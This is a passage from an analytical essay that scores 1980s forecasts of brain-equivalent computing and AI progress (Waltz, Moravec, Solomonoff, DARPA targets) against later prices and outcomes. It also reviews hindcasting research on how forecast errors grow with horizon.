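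A machine that already existed was powerful enough by Hillis's measure but too weak by a factor of twenty million by Waltz's, even though the two men worked for the same company and were writing in the same journal issue. At the memory trend of a tenfold gain every five years, closing that gap would take more than 36 years.

The estimates differ partly because Schwartz's figures, which Waltz used, were for the whole brain, while Hillis counted only acquired knowledge and the speed of access to it. Hillis thought much of the brain's machinery for seeing and moving might be unnecessary for thought. His example was a small area at the back of the brain that combines the images from the two eyes. People with damage there have trouble with their sight but show no obvious difficulty in thinking. He admitted that this was a simple case and that one part of the brain may compensate for another, which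 makes it hard to tell what could be left out.

Hillis's estimate is also suspiciously convenient. He said it was "not entirely coincidence" that the Connection Machine matched it so well. He also acknowledged that most of the measured evidence instead suggested that the brain goes through items one after another when it reasons. For example, people take longer to retrieve an item from a longer list. Hillis guessed that these experiments are misleading. An estimate like this is too weak to support a date, but its weakness doesn't make Schwartz's larger figure reliable.

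In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, started instead from the retina, the part of the nervous system whose job is easiest to compare with a computer program's. He estimated how much computing a machine would need to do the retina's work and scaled that up to the whole brain, arriving at about ten trillion operations a second. Even if each operation handles 32 bits, this is about 200,000 times less than the figure Waltz used.

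Moravec then extended the trend in the price of computing since the beginning of the twentieth century, when people calculated with mechanical machines. He estimated that the computing power a dollar could buy had grown about a thousandfold every twenty years, or doubled every two years. He concluded that a $10 million supercomputer would match the brain before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. He expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years, or by about 2038.

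Moravec's supercomputer date is almost the same as Waltz's date for processing, even though they disagreed enormously about the brain. The dates are close partly because Waltz assumed that computing power would double twice as fast, so the two forecasts don't confirm each other. At Moravec's rate of growth, Waltz's date would have been 2031.

Ray Solomonoff's 1985 forecast differs in the same two inputs. He assumed a four-year doubling time, the slowest of the three, but a price of only $10 million for a brain's worth of computing. Waltz's numbers imply a price of $80 trillion for the processors alone. That is eight million times as much, a difference of 23 doublings, which would take 92 years at Solomonoff's rate.

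The table keeps Waltz's gap of four million fixed and changes only the assumed growth rate. Every row starts in 1987, and the last column gives the year in which $20 million would buy the brain's processing power.

| Assumed growth in computing power per dollar | Doubling time | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Programme target throughout | 12 months | 2009 |
| Programme target for ten years, then the memory trend | 12 months, then 18 | 2015 |
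| Memory trend, adjusted for inflation | 16 months | 2016 |
| Memory trend as Waltz used it | 18 months | 2020 |
| Moravec's long-run trend | 2 years | 2031 |
| Solomonoff's assumption | 4 years | 2075 |

Waltz gave the fall in memory prices since 1950 as ten-millionfold, or a hundred-millionfold after adjusting for inflation. His dates use the smaller figure. If the $20 million budget is in 1987 dollars, the larger figure is the right one, and using it, as in the row with the inflation adjustment, brings the date four years closer. The choice between the two figures has nothing to do with AI, but it shifts the forecast by more than the programme target shifts the date of the complete machine.

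All three forecasters extended trends in the price of computing, and all had evidence of real growth, but they disagreed by a factor of four about its speed. Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of years and some from the choice of product, since memory chips and complete computers don't necessarily get cheaper at the same rate. Moravec's series is the longest, which makes it less sensitive to a single decade of fast growth. Waltz's argument for using memory prices is better suited to a machine built from thousands of identical chips. It isn't obvious which approach a forecaster in 1988 should have preferred, and an honest forecaster would have given both dates.

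### Programmes as part of the trend

Moravec's and Solomonoff's calculations did not depend on a national programme. Moravec's curve covered several changes of technology, from mechanical calculators to vacuum tubes, transistors and chips. It also included some government projects, such as the wartime ENIAC, which the US Army paid for, so his trend already reflected public projects of the usual kind.

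Brian Gaines came closer to treating the Japanese project itself as a product of the trend. He divided the history of computing into generations of about eight years. He found that the number of gates on a chip doubled every eighteen months from 1973 to 1984, a rate that gives a fortyfold increase over eight years. He described the fifth generation as the point where several maturing technologies would come together, including dense chips, large databases, AI and better ways for people to communicate with computers. In his account, the Japanese announcement shocked the West into noticing how far computing had already come.

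On this view, even raising the forecast to account for the Japanese project would be double counting. Gaines's argument is strongest for hardware, where he had measurements. It is weaker for AI, because a computer with forty times as many gates doesn't necessarily understand speech any better. The project's designers were counting on logic programming to turn the extra power into reasoning, and nobody could tell from past trends whether it would.

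The Office of Technology Assessment found a similar mixture of public and private effort in the United States. It called the federal government a major driver of advanced computer architecture because scientists and the military needed unusually powerful machines. The government paid for research and bought the most advanced computers, which gave manufacturers a reason to build them.

The agency left open whether the foreign programmes would succeed, but warned that software for advanced computer designs was difficult to write and would become more so as the designs grew more varied and complex. This is a problem for Waltz's hardware forecast as well as for AI, because a parallel machine's useful speed can be far below its peak speed if programmers can't keep all the processors busy. Waltz saw two practical solutions. Programmers could write one program that every processor runs on its own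 share of the data, or they could build machines that learn, so that each processor ends up with different instructions that nobody had to write.

### From hardware to intelligence

Waltz thought that hardware would probably be the easiest part of making machines as intelligent as people, and that understanding the mind, collecting the necessary knowledge and building the software would take until well after 2017. He wrote that even a machine with the right hardware and initial structure might need as long as a person does, twenty years, to reach adult competence. If the structure had been ready in 2017, the first such machine would have reached that level in 2037. He expected more than one attempt to be necessary, and a second, begun after the first had failed in 2037, would have ended in 2057.

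He also looked at the trend in AI itself. He wrote that anyone who extended current trends would have to conclude that machines as intelligent as humans would take "a very long time indeed". He gave no number, and estimating one would have been hard because the field had no measure of general intelligence to plot. This was also a baseline forecast, but its result was very different from 2017 or 2020. The forecast depended far more on whether one extended the price of memory or the abilities of AI programs than on whether DARPA would meet its target.

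Waltz thought the slow trend resulted from a bad method, so he did not adopt it as his own forecast. For thirty years, most AI researchers had built programs that search a branching tree of possible steps, using rules of thumb to pick a promising branch and backing up to try another when they get stuck. This works when a person supplies the problem and there are only a few possible moves. Waltz could not see how it would ever work for a machine that has to choose its own goals in a world with an immense number of possible situations.

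Hand-written rules had a similar problem. Suppose a programmer writes a rule that birds can fly. Penguins and ostriches are exceptions, so the programmer adds a condition for flightless species. But a dead bird can't fly either, and neither can one with its feet stuck in cement. However many conditions the programmer adds, someone can think of another exception. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, called this the qualification problem. It was a reason to think that more years of writing rules would not produce general intelligence, and that slow progress with rules was poor evidence about programs that learn.

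The early evidence for learning programs was promising but very limited. NETtalk used a neural network, a set of simple units joined by connections whose strengths change during training. It began in a random state, and after repeated training on the pronunciation of about 4,500 words it could pronounce new English words fairly accurately. Waltz and his colleague Craig Stanfill had built a system that diagnosed patients by finding the most similar earlier cases. It needed no hand-written rules, and people could teach it by adding cases. But it didn't use patients' medical histories, and it couldn't infer that the dose of a drug should depend on a person's weight.

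Waltz thought that this sort of learning would produce only parts of an intelligent system. He doubted that a large network with random connections could learn the organisation of an entire mind, because babies don't start out with random connections. At two months old they show surprise when an object vanishes or seems to pass through another one. Newborn horses can walk and find their mother's milk within minutes. Animals have a lot built in before they start learning, and nobody knew how to build it into a machine.

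Seymour Papert of MIT, in the opening essay of the same Daedalus issue, had a more basic objection to inferring a mind from small experiments. He complained that researchers described results from a small group of simulated neurons and then went straight on to explain how a person can walk and think at the same time. He compared this with trying to learn how tigers got their stripes by studying the origin of life. Even if one mechanism underlies everything, he argued, knowing it doesn't explain everything built from it. Papert was not neutral, since he and Marvin Minsky had written a famous attack on early neural networks. But his objection applies equally to forecasters who infer thinking from the number of operations a computer performs per second.

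Hillis was more hopeful because he thought people might create intelligence without fully understanding it. He gave two examples. Physicists can simulate a flowing liquid with billions of particles that all move at the same speed on a hexagonal grid and bounce off one another. Real molecules behave quite differently, yet the simulation produces realistic whirlpools and turbulence. Hillis had also bred computer programs that sort numbers. He let the most efficient ones produce offspring, with occasional random mutations, and after tens of thousands of generations he had very good sorting programs whose workings he did not understand in detail.

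If intelligence can emerge in this way, much of the work is what Armstrong and colleagues later called grind, and a forecast based on computing power makes much more sense. But both examples show how much people had to know in advance. The physicists knew enough about liquids to choose which properties to keep, and Hillis knew exactly what it means to sort a list correctly. There was no comparable test for a program on its way to general intelligence. Hillis admitted that if his simulation had failed to produce working programs, he would have had very little idea how to fix it. He called his larger hope a dream, and said he was moved more by hope than by the probability of success.

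Solomonoff went from hardware to ability by setting out six future milestones, beginning with a very general theory of problem solving and ending with a machine many times as capable as the whole community of computer scientists. Progress could speed up at the later milestones, because machines that can do research would help to improve their successors. If the research community's total ability first doubles in four years, and each doubling makes the community work twice as fast, the next doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on. The total time never exceeds eight years, however many doublings occur. Solomonoff called the end of such a series the "infinity point". Real growth has limits, so the calculation suggests only that progress could become very rapid before something else holds it back.

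Solomonoff's argument goes beyond plain trend extrapolation because he expected AI itself to become one of the causes of growth. Extending a constant doubling time assumes that those causes will stay roughly the same. His argument doesn't need a national programme, but it requires machines that can already do research, so forecasters can't use it to estimate when the first such machines will arrive.

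Papert gave a small example of how badly even an insider could judge the near future. When he attended a planning meeting for the journal issue in late 1985, he knew that research on neural networks was growing, but he wrote that he would not have believed anyone who told him it would soon become the central subject wherever people discussed AI. Nobody at the meeting suggested it would. When the issue appeared just over two years later, many of its contributors were writing almost entirely about neural networks, and Papert had to explain the change to readers who had not kept up.

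## How the 1980s forecasts came out

Most of the dates that 1980s forecasters gave for computer hardware have passed, so anyone can check those forecasts against prices. Their forecasts of what machines would be able to do are harder to score, partly because the forecasters rarely said what would count as success.

### What $20 million bought

In his Daedalus essay, Waltz expected a computer with the brain's processing power, which he put at 7.2 × 10^19 bits of calculation a second, to cost $20 million by 2012. Computer makers now quote speed in floating-point operations a second, where one operation adds or multiplies two numbers. Checking his forecast therefore requires a price per operation and a way to convert operations into bits.

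Grace (2015) estimated that about $3 bought a billion operations a second in 2015, and that the price was falling tenfold roughly every four years. At that rate, the price in 2012 was about $17, or 10^(3/4) ≈ 5.6 times the 2015 price. A buyer with $20 million could have bought about 1.2 × 10^15 operations a second in 2012.

The price of an actual machine supports a similar estimate. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) reports that Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured their combined speed at over ten trillion operations a second. That is about $600 per billion operations a second. If the price fell by a steady percentage each year from that figure to Grace's $3, it was about $13 in 2012, which is close to $17.

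The conversion from operations to bits matters much more. Modern operations often use 32-bit numbers, so each operation could count as 32 bits of calculation. Then $20 million bought 3.8 × 10^16 bits a second in 2012, and Waltz missed by a factor of about 1,900. But the Connection Machine's processors worked on one bit at a time, and multiplying two 32-bit numbers by long multiplication takes 32 × 32, or 1,024, one-bit steps. If each operation counts as 1,024 bits of calculation, he missed by a factor of about 60. Waltz wrote only of "bits a second", which could mean either.

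Waltz's forecast would have been more accurate if he had ignored DARPA's promise of a thousandfold gain per decade. His own figures for memory prices implied a hundredfold gain per decade, which would have led him to forecast 2020. What $20 million could buy grew about 85-fold per decade between 1987 and 2012 on the generous count, and about 21-fold on the strict one. If prices kept falling at Grace's rate after 2015, $20 million would have been enough to meet his target in about 2019 on the generous count and 2025 on the strict one.

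Waltz's forecast required 4 × 10^16 bytes of memory, or 40 million gigabytes, to cost $20 million by 2017, which is 50 cents a gigabyte. Main memory actually sold for roughly $5 to $10 a gigabyte that year, 10 to 20 times more than the forecast required. These are rounded retail prices, not a carefully compiled series, but they would have to be at least ten times too high for the forecast to be right.

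Waltz was only slightly wrong about the rate. He assumed that the price of memory would fall tenfold every five years. Memory cost about $500,000 a gigabyte in 1987, and by 2017 the price had fallen between 50,000-fold and 100,000-fold, which is tenfold every six years or slightly more. Over three decades, this difference made his forecast wrong by a factor of ten to twenty.

Waltz's footnote about disks was much more accurate. Hard disks cost about three cents a gigabyte in 2017, so $20 million would have bought about 17 times the capacity he wanted. Disk prices had fallen below the 50 cents a gigabyte his forecast required around the middle of the 2000s, which fits his "well before" 2017. But disks are far slower than main memory, so they would be a poor substitute if thinking requires a machine to search most of its knowledge several times a second, as Hillis supposed.

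The $20 million in these figures is not adjusted for inflation. American consumer prices roughly doubled between 1987 and the 2010s, so adjusting for inflation would roughly double the budget and halve each shortfall, but the two missed forecasts would still have been wrong.

### Moravec's rising estimate of the brain

In *Mind Children*, Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach ten trillion operations a second, his estimate for the brain, before 2010. A Virginia Tech supercomputer reached that speed by 2004 for $6 million, but by then Moravec had raised his estimate for the brain tenfold.

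Moravec's estimates of the brain's computing power had been rising for decades. He says that in 1974 he counted the brain's switching operations and got about one trillion operations a second. He reached the ten trillion in *Mind Children* by allowing a billion operations a second for the retina's detection of edges and motion, then scaling up by the number of neurons in the brain. In the 1990s he got 100 trillion by scaling by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

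A tenfold increase in the requirement takes 3.3 doublings, so with his two-year doubling time it should have delayed his dates by almost seven years. His supercomputer forecast still holds under the higher requirement. At $600 per billion operations, 100 trillion would have cost $60 million in 2004, and if the price then fell steadily towards Grace's figure, the cost would have reached $10 million by about 2008.

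His date for a $1,000 computer also stayed at about 2030 after the revision, because new data from the 1990s appeared to show prices falling faster. In 2009 he reversed his reading of the 1990s, writing in a passage Grace quotes that cost reductions had "abated" since 1990 and that closing the gap would take another 20 or 30 years. Grace knew of no evidence for this slowdown, and found that prices in 2015 were close to what his 1997 graph had predicted.

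The largest change in Moravec's forecasts came from the budget he assumed. In 1974 he thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo moon programme could connect a million of Intel's new single-chip computers within ten years, for a few billion dollars. By the end of the 1970s he could see that no such programme was coming. He then imagined an effort like those of the nuclear weapons laboratories, which would need about twenty years, but by the mid-1980s he had given up on that too. Reducing the budget from $3 billion to $1,000 requires the price of computing to fall three-million-fold, which takes 43 years at his doubling time, while the hundredfold rise in his estimate of the brain's computing power adds only 13 years.

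Forecasters still disagree about the right budget. Moravec thought nobody would waste a machine costing tens of millions of dollars on work any person could do, so he based his forecast on when the price would fall to $1,000. Grace calculated that a computer that lasts three years and replaces a worker paid $50 an hour should be worth about $1 million. At her rate of price decline, the larger budget brings the date forward by twelve years, even with the same assumptions about computers and brains.

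Solomonoff was much too cautious about prices. He expected a thousandfold fall to take 40 years, from 1985 to 2025. At the growth rates calculated above from Waltz's machine, it took 15 to 23 years.

| Hardware forecast | Due | What happened | Verdict | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million buys the brain's processing power | 2012 | It bought between 1/1,900 and 1/60 of the target | Missed, by about 7 to 13 years at Grace's rate | Waltz in Daedalus; price from Grace |
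| $20 million buys the brain's memory | 2017 | It bought between 1/20 and 1/10 of the target | Missed | Waltz in Daedalus; round retail prices |
| Disks hold as much at an affordable price | Well before 2017 | Prices were low enough by the mid-2000s | Right | Waltz in Daedalus; round retail prices |
| $10 million buys ten trillion operations a second | Before 2010 | Virginia Tech paid $6 million by 2004 | Right, and early | *Mind Children*; price from Moravec |
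| $1,000 buys ten trillion operations a second | 2030 | Grace's price trend gives about 2021 | Probably early | *Mind Children*; price from Grace |
| Computing becomes a thousand times cheaper | 2025 | It took until some time between 2000 and 2008 | Much too slow | Solomonoff |

### Robots, speech and rules

If only hardware had been missing, someone should have built a human-level machine soon after computing reached these prices. Grace calculated that a brain's worth of computing cost about $3 an hour in 2015, by Moravec's latest estimate. She wrote that if he was right, and hardware mattered much more than software, "we would already be in the robot revolution".

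Other estimates of the computing needed to match the brain leave more room for hardware to be the obstacle. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that running a copy of a human brain in software would take between 10^18 and 10^25 operations a second, depending on how much biological detail the copy needs. Grace put the cost of that computing at between $100,000 and $1 trillion an hour. The absence of human-level machines in 2015 was therefore evidence against the smaller estimates or against the idea that hardware is enough, but it didn't show which was wrong.

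Price is also a poor guide to the computing power researchers use. Moravec recalls that the computers available for AI and robotics stayed at about a million operations a second for decades. The price of such a machine fell from a million dollars in the 1970s to tens of thousands by the mid-1980s. Researchers' computers began to speed up only around 1990, and were a hundred times faster by the middle of the decade, when robots first drove long distances at speed. Anyone who had measured AI research by computing power per dollar would have expected that progress much earlier.

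The period's easiest robot forecast to check is for the number of robots in American factories. Esquire's *Industrial Robots* (1983) predicted that it would rise from just over 6,000 to between 100,000 and 200,000 by 1990, which meant four to five doublings in about seven years. There were roughly 40,000 robots in 1990, so even the lower prediction was more than twice the actual number, though the stock had still grown more than sixfold.

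Whether a forecast looked accurate could depend on the definition of a robot. The U.S. International Trade Commission noted that Japan and some other countries counted hand-operated manipulators and machines with a fixed sequence of movements as robots, while the United States did not. A forecaster who mixed Japanese and American counts would have started from the wrong trend.

Esquire also wrote that robot vision and touch were "quickly being perfected". Ayres (1981) had found crude versions of both senses, mostly in research laboratories, while factories used robots where engineers had removed practically all the variation from the work. The MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks (1988) wrote in *AI*, a column for a manufacturing magazine, that robots had been useful but less so than people had predicted. He blamed the difficulty of programming them, their inflexibility and the problem of fitting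 them into a whole factory. Demonstrations had hidden these problems and the amount of capital a working factory needs.

Speech recognition came closer to its schedule. DARPA had wanted computers to understand 10,000 spoken words in an office by the early 1990s. Later in the decade, office workers could buy programs with larger vocabularies, including Dragon NaturallySpeaking. In *ARPA and SCI*, Gwern traces that program to statistical methods that DARPA had supported. According to CRA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, speech recognition took four decades of research to mature, most of it in universities. DARPA's programme paid for a late part of that research, which may be why its target was reasonable.

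Waltz made predictions about abilities as well, and one has proved very accurate. He wrote that machine-readable encyclopedias, dictionaries and texts would eventually let machines absorb "book knowledge" quite readily. Language models, which are neural networks that learn from enormous amounts of text, now do this. He also expected intelligent machines to seem alien, with abilities well above people's in some respects.

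Waltz was less accurate about how far learning would go. He thought networks that start from random connections would produce only separate parts of a mind. Language models start from random connection strengths and learn grammar, facts, translation and programming in one training process. Engineers still design their structure in advance, and it is debatable whether these abilities amount to a mind, but they are far more than he expected from a single network.

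| Capability forecast or target | Due | What happened | Verdict | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 to 200,000 robots in US factories | 1990 | Roughly 40,000 | Too high by a factor of 2.5 to 5 | Esquire; round count |
| Computers understand 10,000 spoken words in an office | Early 1990s | Office products did so later in the decade | A few years late | DARPA; outcome partly from *ARPA and SCI* |
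| Expert systems run 30,000 rules at 12,000 a second | Early 1990s | The hardware arrived but the rules did not scale | Missed | DARPA; outcome from *ARPA and SCI* |
| Military vehicles drive themselves | Early 1990s | Small changes in the road confused them | Missed by decades | DARPA; outcome from *ARPA and SCI* |
| Machines readily absorb knowledge from texts | "Eventually" | Language models do | Right, but undated | Waltz in Daedalus |
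| Software for human-level intelligence takes until well after 2017 | After 2017 | Nobody had it in 2017 | Right about 2017 | Waltz in Daedalus |
| Robots with human intelligence are common | About 2038 | | Not yet due | *Mind Children* |

### Leaving out the programmes

A forecaster in 1983 who assumed no breakthroughs from the national programmes would have been right about nearly everything that mattered in AI for the next ten years. Neither Japan nor DARPA built a general reasoning machine. Companies found practical uses for expert systems, but in 1988 Brooks was already describing the "bust side" of the expert systems boom.

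Omitting the programmes would also have improved the hardware forecasts. Waltz's is the clearest case. He used DARPA's target for one calculation and past prices for the other, and the growth rate from past prices was more accurate for both. Moravec's 1974 forecast failed for a more basic reason, since it relied on a programme that no government ever started. He could have avoided this with a conditional forecast, saying that an Apollo-scale effort would take ten years without predicting that there would be one.

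Forecasts for narrower fields, such as speech recognition or military logistics in the 1990s, would have been better if they had counted on DARPA's support. But forecasters would also have needed to know which DARPA projects to believe in, and DARPA's promises were little help in judging that. It set numerical targets for both speech and expert systems, and came reasonably close in only one of the two fields.

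### Extending slow progress

The other assumption, that recent trends would continue, predicted hardware progress well but AI progress badly. Waltz pointed out that extending the field's own progress in 1988 implied a very long wait for human-level machines. That forecast looked sensible for about the next twenty years, but it failed over four decades because it was based on the pace of a method that researchers later stopped using for most of the hard problems.

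Sets of rules improved slowly partly because people had to write them by hand. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the writing of a huge operating system at IBM, argued that adding programmers doesn't necessarily speed up a software project, and that the best team has about five people. Waltz borrowed this argument in Daedalus. A program with anything like human knowledge would be much larger than any yet written, so Waltz concluded that it would have to learn much of its structure from experience. If he was right, faster computers would help AI far more once machines were learning.

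Waltz also described an obstacle, the credit assignment problem. When a network with billions of simple units gets something right or wrong, the training method has to work out which connections to change. Waltz thought this was fairly tractable when the reward comes immediately, because the method can strengthen the connections of units that were active in the right direction and weaken the others. If the reward comes much later, as when a robot makes one bad turn and gets lost ten minutes afterwards, the system has to store its earlier states and work out which of them was responsible. By 1988 researchers had made promising progress on delayed rewards, but the problem was far from solved.

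Learning also needed examples. The speech program NETtalk trained on only about 4,500 words, and learning even moderately complex behaviour took tens of thousands of trials. The National Academies observe that learning systems took off as the amount and complexity of data grew dramatically. From the 2010s, neural networks trained on far larger collections took over most work in vision, speech and translation, where hand-written rules had done poorly.

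The steady fall in the price of computing therefore helped end the trend of slow progress in AI. A forecaster who extended both trends in 1988 would have assumed, perhaps unknowingly, that cheaper computing would never make a different method practical. Waltz noticed this assumption, so he trusted the hardware trend and rejected the AI trend.

Progress in AI depended on new ideas as well as faster hardware. In the early 1970s, Moravec recalls, his adviser John McCarthy held that existing computers were fast enough and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs, jokingly "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". McCarthy was surely wrong about the computers, since a million operations a second was not enough for even simple stereo vision at the speed a robot needed. But he had a point about ideas, because the neural networks of the 1960s had serious limits that more speed alone would not have removed. Researchers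 had to find ways to train networks with several layers, and nobody could have predicted when they would do so from the trend in computer prices.

In 1988 Brooks knew about the new neural networks and how much faster computers had become, but he still doubted the networks because excitement about them in the early 1960s had come to little. He forecast slow progress, with researchers unlocking intelligence one process at a time and having many practical successes along the way. His forecast was a better guide to roughly the next two decades than the start-up companies' business plans, but a poor guide to the period after that, when one general method improved many abilities together.

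### Did the programmes help indirectly?

The case for the programmes is stronger when hardware is considered. Neural networks became practical on machines that do many calculations at once, and DARPA paid for a lot of early work on such machines. Gwern notes in *ARPA and SCI* that several experimental parallel computers of the 1980s, including Caltech's Cosmic Cube, Columbia's Non-Von and the Connection Machine, got chips from MOSIS, DARPA's chip-making service. So did early designers of graphics hardware, and graphics processors later became the standard machines for training neural networks. On this argument, forecasts that left out the programmes omitted one of the causes of the breakthrough that ended the slow trend.

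The price data give it some support. The growth rates above start from the Connection Machine, so they leave out the twentyfold cost advantage that Waltz claimed for it over conventional supercomputers. If we start from a conventional machine instead, what $20 million could buy grew 71-fold to 283-fold per decade from 1987 to 2012. The upper figure is well above the memory trend, so DARPA may have contributed to a real jump in the late 1980s.

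There are good reasons not to credit it with the whole twentyfold gain. Waltz's employer sold the machine, and he thought economics was pushing the industry towards parallel computers anyway. DARPA also backed chips made of gallium arsenide, a faster-switching alternative to silicon. Gwern points out that they never grew beyond a small niche, even though companies had strong reasons to want a replacement. Silicon chips kept getting faster without them. Without MOSIS, some of the designers who used it would have found another way to make their chips, though students with a few hundred dollars probably would not have.

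Government money may even have slowed neural networks down. Papert, writing in Daedalus, retells the field's history as a fairy tale in which two sisters, one building networks and the other writing programs, compete for the favour of "Lord DARPA". He and Minsky are the huntsmen whom the jealous programming sister sends to kill her rival. Papert thought the story exaggerated what their book had proved, since the proofs covered only a limited class of networks. But he admitted that the book was partly motivated by hostility, and that he and Minsky had thought research money was being wasted on networks. For the next decade most of the rewards went to the programming side. If a funding agency can help a field by paying for machines, it can also hold one back by paying for its competitor, and nobody has a reliable estimate of either effect.

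For a forecaster in the 1980s, when the programme's indirect benefits reached AI matters more than whether it deserves credit for them. They took twenty to thirty years to arrive, through graphics hardware designed to draw pictures. DARPA had not promised this, so believing its plan would not have helped anyone predict it. A forecaster who kept updating the trend would have included cheaper parallel computing, to the extent that it showed up in prices, without making any allowance for the programme.

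### Scoring with the answers known

These verdicts come from a few forecasts, which are not a fair sample. Waltz, Moravec and Solomonoff published their assumptions, whereas people who guessed carelessly in conversation left nothing to score, and neither did careful people who chose not to give a date. Several forecasts also use the same few indicators, so the rapid fall in computing prices does not count as two independent successes for Waltz and Moravec.

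Forecasters can misreport their own predictions. In 2004, Moravec wrote that in the mid-1980s he had expected ten trillion operations a second in a $10,000 computer by "about 2020 or 2030". *Mind Children* gave the price as $1,000. At his doubling time, that tenfold difference equals almost seven years of progress, enough to make a forecast that narrowly failed count as a success.

Vague wording is harder to correct than a wrong price. In his 1988 column, Brooks made fun of a Stanford professor who, he said, had predicted in 1962 that programming would be obsolete by 1963 because people would talk to neural networks in English. When Brooks republished the column 37 years later, he checked the paper by the professor, Bernard Widrow. It described a machine with six artificial neurons and 102 adjustable connections, a quarter of which had not been working because of bad soldering and other manufacturing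 faults. Widrow planned to expand it to about 1,500 connections in the next year. He had written that people would teach such machines in "the language of men", which Brooks had taken to mean English. Brooks now admitted that he had overstated the claim.

By the time of that second reading, people were asking neural networks in English to write programs. Brooks accepted that Widrow had been right about the direction but still thought the prediction had been unwarranted, because the networks that did this needed decades of research and more than a billion times as many connections as Widrow had planned.

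## What studies from the 1990s to the 2010s found about extrapolation

A few forecasters from one decade can be right by luck, so a fair test of extrapolation needs many technologies and many starting years. In the 2010s, researchers ran such tests on old price records using hindcasting, which means picking a past year, making a forecast from the earlier data alone, and comparing the forecast with what happened next.

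### Choosing between curves

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six formulas on 62 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and beer. The data for each technology covered 10 to 39 years of inflation-adjusted unit costs and production. In their general version of Moore's law, cost falls by a steady percentage each year. In Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aeroplanes in 1936, cost falls by a steady percentage each time the total number ever made doubles.

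Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The economist William Nordhaus had proposed a formula that combines the two. It fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. A curve with more adjustable numbers can fit chance variations in the old data that won't recur, so a good fit to the past is weak evidence that a curve will forecast well.

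Nagy and colleagues measured errors on a logarithmic scale, which treats a forecast of twice the true cost as just as wrong as a forecast of half. The square root of this error grew by about 0.025 for each extra year ahead, so the error itself grew at an increasing rate. Using solar data up to 2009, they forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents a kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error of a factor of two either way, and 2 cents in 2030, with a typical error of a factor of about five.

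The two leading laws are hard to tell apart because production of most technologies has also grown exponentially. If cost falls in proportion to e^(−at) and total production grows in proportion to e^(gt), where a and g are the yearly rates, eliminating t gives

cost ∝ (total production)^(−a/g)

Under Wright's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The cost of solar panels fell by about 10% a year while production doubled roughly every three years, so each doubling came with a fall in cost of about a quarter.

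Suppose a technology's production doubles every three years and its price falls by a quarter over the same period. If a government programme then makes production double every eighteen months, the price should fall by a quarter every eighteen months under Wright's law, but still every three years under Moore's law. The two laws therefore have different implications for whether a national programme can speed up a trend by building or buying far more machines. Nagy and colleagues could not determine which law was right, because they had too few technologies whose production had not grown exponentially. Later hindcasts in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) could not determine this either, since the two laws' forecasts missed in the same direction and by similar amounts in the vast majority of cases. Moore's law can thus pass a hindcast even if progress depends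 on effort rather than time.

### How errors grow with distance

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) aimed to forecast a range of prices with probabilities attached. They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. In their main test, they based each forecast on only six years of prices and looked up to twenty years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts to check.

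Researchers modelled the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a fixed average amount, the drift, plus a random shock. Shocks have permanent effects, so if a shortage raises the price this year, next year's fall starts from the higher price. Someone who fits an ordinary trend line assumes instead that the price will return to the line.

Their formula for the uncertainty follows from this model in a few steps. Let σ be the standard deviation of the yearly shocks (their typical size), m the number of past yearly changes and τ the number of years ahead. The forecaster estimates the drift by averaging the m past changes. Each change contains a shock with variance σ², so the variance of the average is σ²/m. The forecaster then applies the estimated drift τ times, which multiplies any error in it by τ and the variance of that error by τ². This contributes σ²τ²/m.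 Meanwhile τ new shocks will arrive, contributing σ²τ. Past and future shocks are independent, so the variances add:

forecast variance = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

With ten past yearly changes, which require eleven annual prices, the bracket is 2 + 4/10 = 2.4 for a forecast two years ahead and 20 + 400/10 = 60 for one twenty years ahead. The longer forecast's variance is 25 times as large, so its typical error on the logarithmic scale is five times as large. The table gives typical errors for computer memory chips, for which Farmer and Lafond estimated σ at 0.38. Each error is one standard deviation, converted back into a price ratio.

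| Years ahead | Variance from future shocks | Variance from misjudged drift | Total, in units of σ² | Typical error in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 2.4 | Factor of 1.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | Factor of 2.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | Factor of 5.5 |
| 20 | 20 | 40 | 60 | Factor of 19 |

The price of memory chips fell by about 36% a year on average. At that pace, a factor of 1.8 equals 1.3 years of progress, and a factor of 19 equals six and a half years. A longer record reduces only the uncertainty about the drift, which is the average yearly change. With forty past changes, the variance of a twenty-year forecast would fall from 60 to 30 times the variance of a single year's change, and even an unlimited record would leave it at 20 times.

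Waltz's 1988 memory forecast missed by a factor of 10 to 20, which is an ordinary error by this measure. With 35 years of past prices and a horizon of about 30 years, the bracketed term is roughly 56 and the typical error is a factor of 17. But he gave a single date, and his readers had no way of knowing how uncertain it was.

The formula also helps with the decision to leave out national programmes. An eightfold gain from a programme would be well above the typical error in a two-year forecast of memory prices, but below the typical error in a twenty-year forecast. Ignoring such a programme in a long-range forecast of hardware prices may be a mistake, but other errors will probably be larger.

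Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies also improved more erratically, so choosing a fast-moving indicator makes forecast dates only somewhat more reliable. By their fitted relation, a twenty-year forecast based on ten past changes has a typical error equal to about nine years of progress for a technology improving at 5% a year, and about six years for one improving ten times as fast.

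Actual squared errors were about twice as large as the basic formula predicts. Farmer and Lafond corrected this by letting part of each shock carry over into the following year, so that good years tend to follow good years. With the correction, the typical errors for memory chips become a factor of 2 after two years and about 50 after twenty. But they chose the strength of the carry-over, 0.63, to match the errors. The average they measured in the technologies was only about 0.25, so something else may also be making the forecasts worse. They thought that using a single value for all technologies was probably wrong.

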